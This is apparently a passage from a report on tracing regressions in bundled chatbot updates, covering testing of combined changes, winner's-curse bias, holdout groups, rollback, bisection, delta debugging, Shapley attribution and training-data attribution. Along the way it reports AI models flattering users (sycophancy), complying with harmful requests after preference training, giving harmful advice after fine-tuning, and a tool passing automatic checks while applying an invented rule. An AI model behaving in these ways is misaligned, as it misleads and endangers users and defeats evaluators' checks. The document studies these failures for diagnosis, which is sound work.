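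The same error is easy to make with chatbots. Suppose one team tests a memory feature for recall, another tests a feedback signal for user satisfaction, and only the bundle is tested for sycophancy. If the bundle fails, the combination will seem to be the cause, even though the feedback signal alone may have caused all of the sycophancy. To find out, the teams need to test each change separately for sycophancy, using the same prompts, grader, system prompt and memory contents as in the bundle's test.

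Testing a bundle also requires scores, not just verdicts. A software test usually passes or fails, but flattery is measured as a rate. If the limit is a rise of 2 points and two changes add 1.5 points each, each passes alone, but the bundle fails because it adds 3 points. Testers who counted only verdicts, as Xia and colleagues do, would record an interaction even though the effects just add up. Xia and colleagues also note that three or more changes may fail together even if every pair works, so the full bundle needs testing even when all pairs pass.

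### Why separate wins overstate the total

Even with identical tests, the sum of the separate results can poorly predict the bundle's effect, because teams ship the changes that tested well, and testing well is partly luck. Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, explains that a company is more likely to launch a feature when the test has overestimated its effect. Adding up the estimates for launched features therefore exaggerates their total impact. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, studied this bias in large-scale A/B testing. According to *MUSE* (2025), they examined how adding up only the significant results inflates the total, and proposed estimates that correct for it.

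If a test's estimate is normally distributed around the true effect $\Delta$ with standard error $\tau$, and the company launches when the estimate exceeds $k$, the average overestimate among launched changes is

$$\tau \, \frac{\varphi(z)}{1 - \Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{k - \Delta}{\tau}$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Suppose the standard error is 0.5 points and the company launches whatever is significantly positive, which means an estimate above 0.98:

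| True gain | Chance of launch | Average estimate if launched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 85% | 1.64 |

If ten launched changes each had a true gain of 0.5 points, their estimated gains would add up to about 12.5 points. The bundle would gain only 5 points if the effects add. A team that doesn't know about this bias could easily conclude that the changes had cancelled one another out.

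The same selection makes harms look too small. Suppose a change adds 2.5 points of flattery, the test has a standard error of 1 point, and a change passes only if its estimate is below 2. This change would pass about 31% of the time, with an average estimate of only 1.4 points when it did. A bundle of ten such changes would raise flattery by 25 points, even if the changes didn't interact, while their separate estimates would add up to about 14. A team should test the accepted changes again on fresh prompts or users before it looks for interactions.

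*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) considers replication on a large scale too expensive for most companies, and instead corrects the estimates statistically. Such methods pull each estimate towards the typical effect of similar changes, by more when the test was noisy. If the true effects have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the basic correction is

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \tau^2}\,\text{estimate} + \frac{\tau^2}{s^2 + \tau^2}\,\mu$$

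Kessler shows that this removes the bias, even among launched features, if the assumptions about $\mu$ and $s$ are right. The correction can't account for interactions, because each change's data come from a test of that change alone. A company whose past changes were mostly minor prompt edits also has little basis for choosing $\mu$ and $s$ for a new reward signal.

### Holdout groups

A company can measure the combined effect of its releases directly by keeping a small random share of users, called a holdout group, on an old version for months while everyone else receives each new release. The difference between the two groups includes every interaction among the changes and avoids the selection bias that inflates the sum of gains measured in separate tests. Because the old version remains in real use as a fixed reference, a holdout can also reveal a decline too small to notice in any single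 release and effects that take weeks to develop.

A small holdout group makes the comparison less precise. With 2% of users held out, the standard error is about 3.6 times as large as with an even split of the same users. The company also has to keep an old model running and withhold improvements from some people. It can hardly withhold safety fixes, but each fix it gives the holdout group changes the baseline. With chatbots, user habits and stored memories also adapt to the version in use, so after a few months the groups differ in more than their software.

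A holdout also produces results too late to prevent a sudden regression like the one in the GPT-4o update. Holdouts are better suited to detecting slow drift, such as the sycophancy that may have built up over the releases before that update.

Alibaba's sports system shows why the choice of metric still matters in a comparison with a fixed version. Chen and colleagues compared the revised system with an unrevised one in the live product. Factual correctness rose by 10.5 points and the average wait fell by 41.3%. "Response richness" rose by 158.1%, but they measured this by the length of the answers. Some of the extra text was probably useful and some may have been padding. The comparison can't separate the two, and testing with more users or more combinations of changes wouldn't help.

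None of the designs in this section can detect a harm that no metric records, not even a full set of 32 versions, each trained several times and compared with a fixed reference. One tool in the medical-scan study applied an invented rule about rib angles to every image and reported each one as fake, yet it passed every automatic check. Chen and Feng describe it in an audit of the code of all 82 tools. Reading the changes and talking to the model at length can uncover such problems, as OpenAI's testers partly did with GPT-4o. But these methods may produce only an impression that something is off, and a release gate based only on scores would not take that into account.

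## Finding which changes caused a regression

When a bundle of changes causes a regression, the company has to protect its users before it knows which change caused it. Hilton (2017) writes in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that Google's rule is for the team that made the release to roll it back as soon as it finds or reasonably suspects an error, and to investigate afterwards. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* recommends measuring success by how quickly a team limits the harm, because nobody can do much to speed up the search for a cause.

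### Why roll back the whole bundle

The team could instead remove only the change it most suspects, but it may never have tested the remaining combination. Hilton reports that hurried repairs at Google have failed to fix the original problem or made things worse. Even a successful repair can expose other bugs.

Interactions make it riskier to remove only some of the changes. In the tripled-odds example, removing one of the three changes leaves the flattery rate at 8.3%, while removing all three returns it to 1%. Removing the wrong change can also make the regression worse. In the Claude Code case, ending the display experiment first would have exposed more people to the deletion bug, which the experiment was suppressing.

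A full rollback removes every improvement in the bundle. If one change in ten is harmful, users lose nine good ones until the next release. Removing only the suspected change makes more sense when the harm is mild, or when the team already has a tested version without it. Versions trained before release that each leave out one change could serve as replacements.

Rolling back can be difficult too. If a release changes the structure of a database, the old program may not work with it. Hilton recommends first releasing a version that can handle the new structure but has no new features, then changing the database, and then releasing the features. A chatbot update that rewrites users' stored memories could need the same precaution. Hilton also advises teams that haven't rolled back for a few weeks to do so for practice.

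### Bisection

Bisection searches an ordered list of changes. Suppose there are eight, and version $k$ contains the first $k$ of them. Version 0 works and version 8 fails. The team tests version 4. If it fails, one of changes 1 to 4 caused the regression, and if it passes, one of changes 5 to 8 did. Each test halves the list, so eight changes need three tests and 1,000 need about ten.

Bisection assumes that a single change causes the failure and that every later version fails too. Suppose changes 3 and 6 cause a failure only when combined. Versions 4 and 5 pass and version 6 fails, so bisection identifies change 6 as the cause. Removing change 6 fixes the problem, but the team doesn't learn that change 3 was involved. If the two changes had been in the opposite order, bisection would have identified change 3 instead. If two changes each cause the failure independently, bisection finds only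 one of them, and removing that one doesn't fix the failure.

Bisection takes little compute if a team adopts changes one at a time and saves each model, because the intermediate versions already exist. A team that tests changes separately and then combines them has to train those versions first.

### Delta debugging

Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, introduced delta debugging, which does not require the changes to be ordered and can find changes that cause a failure only in combination. It splits the changes in half and tests each half alone. If one half fails, the method continues searching within it. If both pass, the failure must depend on changes from both halves, so the method searches each half in turn while keeping the other applied.

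With eight changes, of which 3 and 6 fail only together, the search goes as follows:

| Test | Changes applied | Result | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Pass | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Pass | The failure needs changes from both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5–8 | Pass | |
| 4 | 3, 4 and 5–8 | Fail | Changes 1 and 2 are not needed |
| 5 | 3 and 5–8 | Fail | Change 3 is needed, and 4 is not |
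| 6 | 1–4 and 5, 6 | Fail | Changes 7 and 8 are not needed |
| 7 | 1–4 and 5 | Pass | Change 6 is needed |
| 8 | 1–4 and 6 | Fail | Change 5 is not needed |

That makes eight tests, compared with 256 for every possible combination. Zeller's example stops after the seventh, but his algorithm as written also runs the eighth, which is needed to rule out the possibility that changes 5 and 6 are both necessary. If the failure needs all eight changes, the method takes 14 tests. In general, it needs fewer than two tests per change.

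The guarantee that it finds a minimal set depends on three assumptions:

- Adding more changes to a failing version never makes it pass. A change that suppresses another's harm, like the display experiment in Claude Code, breaks this assumption.
- Only one set of changes causes the failure.
- Every combination gives a clear result. Some combinations of code don't run at all, and some training recipes may not work without a companion change.

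A harm that builds up gradually violates the second assumption. Suppose a version of the tripled-odds model fails if more than 5% of its replies flatter the user. With any one change, the model passes at 2.9%, and with any two, it fails at 8.3%. If delta debugging splits the changes into A on one side and B and C on the other, it identifies B and C as the cause and rules out A, although all three have the same effect. A different split would rule out a different change. Removing B alone would not fix the regression, because the model still fails with A and C.

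Zeller tried the method on GDB, a debugger, after a new release stopped working with his graphical front end. The release had changed 178,000 lines, which he grouped into 8,721 edits. The search took 470 tests and 48 hours to find the cause, an edit that replaced "arguments" with "argument list" in a message. The new wording was better grammar, but the front end couldn't parse it. Grouping related edits by directory, file and shared names reduced the search to 289 tests and 20 hours. This reduction would matter far more if each test required training a model.

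### When each test is a training run

Both methods can go wrong if the same version sometimes passes and sometimes fails. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) studied 13,600 test failures at Google and found that about 40% were caused by unreliable tests rather than by a change. A team should therefore check that a regression is real before looking for its cause. For a chatbot, the team can first retest the released weights on fresh prompts, which takes little compute. It can then retrain the same bundle to see whether the regression comes from the recipe or from chance in one training run.

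Henderson and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decisions of bisection with probabilities. Their method gives each change a probability of being the culprit and updates it after every test with Bayes' rule. If $f$ is the chance that a good version fails, the chance of a failure at version $i$ when change $j$ is the culprit is

$$P(\text{fail at } i \mid j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \geq j \\ f & \text{if } i < j \end{cases}$$

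When there was a culprit, the method found it 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.1% for ordinary bisection. Its advantage was much larger when there was no culprit.

The formula assumes that a bad version never passes, which is reasonable for many software tests but not for training runs, where chance can make a bad recipe look good. To allow for this, the team can replace the 1 with $1 - m$, where $m$ is the chance that a bad version passes. Suppose $f$ and $m$ are both 10%, all eight changes are equally suspect, and version 4 fails. Each of changes 1 to 4 then has a 22.5% chance of being the cause, and each of changes 5 to 8 has a 2.5% chance. Ordinary bisection would discard changes 5 to 8, even though there is a 10% chance that one of them is the cause.

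Errors accumulate over a search. If each of the eight tests in the delta-debugging example has a 10% chance of being wrong, all eight are right only 43% of the time. Averaging four training runs per test would raise this to about 96%, if the scores are normally distributed and the pass mark lies halfway between the good and bad versions. But the search would then take 32 training runs instead of eight. If it takes that many, a factorial design may be a better choice, and it uses the scores themselves rather than reducing each one to a pass or a fail.

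### Three ways to measure blame

Even perfect measurements don't give a unique answer to how much each change contributed. In the tripled-odds example, adding any one change alone raises the rate by 1.9 percentage points, while removing it from the bundle lowers the rate by 13.1. Neither figure, summed over all the changes, equals the total rise of 20.4 points.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a change's effect over every order in which the team could add the changes. For change $i$ in a set $N$ of $n$ changes, it is

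$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[Y(S \cup \{i\}) - Y(S)\bigr]$$

where $Y(S)$ is the score with the changes in $S$ applied. Each of the three changes is equally likely to come first, second or last, when it would add 1.9, 5.4 or 13.1 points. The average is 6.8, and the three shares add up to the full 20.4. In log-odds, all three measures agree that each change contributes 1.10.

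The measures suit different decisions:

| Decision | Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which change to remove now | Effect of removing it from the bundle | A fall of 13.1 points, which leaves flattery at 8.3% |
| Which change to bring back first after a rollback | Effect of adding it to the old version | A rise of 1.9 points |
| How to divide responsibility among teams | Shapley value | 6.8 points each |

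A large gap between the first two measures shows which changes to retest together. After a rollback, the team also has to measure again each time it restores a change, since restoring the second change would add 5.4 points.

The Shapley value is a poor guide to which change to remove. In the worst case from the first section, the old version scores 50, A alone 54, B alone 56, and both together 48. With two changes, the Shapley value of each is its effect alone plus half the interaction. The interaction is −12, so A gets $4 - 6 = -2$ and B gets $6 - 6 = 0$. This assigns B no blame for the regression, but removing B would raise the score by 6 points and removing A would raise it by 8. Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ changes also requires testing all $2^n$ versions, although averaging over a random sample of the orders in which changes can be added gives an estimate.

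### Tracing behaviour to training data

A training dataset is itself a bundle of thousands of examples, and researchers have tried to find which of them cause a particular behaviour. The direct test is to remove some examples and retrain, but this is expensive. Influence functions instead estimate how much a behaviour $\phi$ would change if example $m$ counted slightly more in training:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla\phi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla\ell_m$$

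Here $\ell_m$ is the model's error on that example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total error. Adding up these scores predicts the effect of a group only if its members don't interact. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that adding the scores counts near-duplicates more than once.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) show how much individual effects can differ from joint ones. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and it then gave harmful answers to about 45% of general questions. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed this rate, and training on only a random 5% was enough to reach it.

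This is the reverse of the tripled-odds example. If the data were divided at random into 20 equal parts, any part alone would raise the rate by about 45 points, but removing any one part from the full set would barely change it. Each part would have a Shapley value of about 2.25 points. A team that tested only by removing one part at a time could wrongly conclude that none of the 20 contributed to the increase.

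Influence scores still identified examples that mattered more than others. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each filtering experiment, so these differences are unlikely to come from chance in a single run. The scores worked best on the model that had produced them, which limits how far a team can rely on a cheaper model to find the examples responsible.

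In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced an unintended harmful behavior in OLMo 2, an earlier open model, to some of its training data. The model had been trained on 378,341 pairs of responses to prefer one response in each pair over the other. Before this training, it almost always refused dangerous requests that came with a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Afterwards, it complied with 7.6% of them. In many of the pairs that caused this change, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the other refused.

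They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses, as the model represents it internally, matched the change in behaviour. They compared this with a ranking based on gradients, then retrained the model after removing the top pairs or reversing the preferences in them. These are the resulting rates of harmful replies:

| Pairs changed | Removed at random | Removed by gradient ranking | Removed by internal ranking | Reversed by internal ranking |
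|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The effects don't look additive. If they were, reversing the highest-ranked pairs should help most, but the first 12,000 reversals lowered the rate by only 1.3 points and the next 18,000 by 4.7. With the gradient ranking, removing more pairs eventually made the model worse. Interactions could explain both patterns, but so could poor rankings or chance. The published intervals cover variation between prompts, not between training runs, and the random removals differ by 1.5 points.

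Retraining measures the joint effect of each group of pairs, including interactions, but the ranking scores pairs one at a time, so it could miss two pairs that cause harm only in combination. Newer methods try to account for such interactions. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) fits a model of how behaviour varies across many subsets of the data, then uses it to estimate Shapley values, interactions and the effect of removing several units together without further retraining. *ProxySPEX* (2025) found both redundant examples and examples that work only in combination, but in an image classifier. Tests on a chatbot regression with known joint causes would be more informative.

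### Tracing behaviour to training stages and reward signals

Comparing saved checkpoints can narrow the search to one stage of training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compared five open models before and after their final stage of reinforcement learning. In 12 of 13 tests, the models were more susceptible after that stage to cues that point towards a particular answer. The comparison measures the stage's effect on these models, but it doesn't show whether the stage would have had the same effect after different earlier training, or which part of the stage was responsible.

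*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) defines a stage's accountability as how differently the model would have behaved without that stage's updates. Because this measure removes one stage at a time, the scores of stages that interact may not add up to the total change.

Reward signals are easier to examine because a team can score existing responses without retraining a model. To investigate ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, OpenAI compared responses to the same task with and without creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

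The same kind of audit could reveal some joint causes. In the dilution example, it would measure how strongly each of the three signals favours the honest or the flattering answer. Researchers could use these three measurements and the weights to calculate which answer has the higher total reward under any combination of signals, including the reversal when both new signals are present. They couldn't use this calculation to predict the effect of training if training normalises the rewards or the model produces responses that the audit didn't include.

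The goblin habit may have had more than one cause. The reward applied only to responses with the Nerdy prompt, but as the habit grew in those responses, it grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt. OpenAI also found many examples containing words such as "goblin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It describes a possible loop in which the reward encourages the habit and later models learn it from earlier models' text. Removing the reward alone might therefore not have been enough to end the habit.

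OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress these mentions. For later training, it removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but it doesn't report the effect of each step separately. To measure each effect, it would need to train one version with only the signal removed and another with only the data filtered, then compare them with a version that had both changes and one that had neither.
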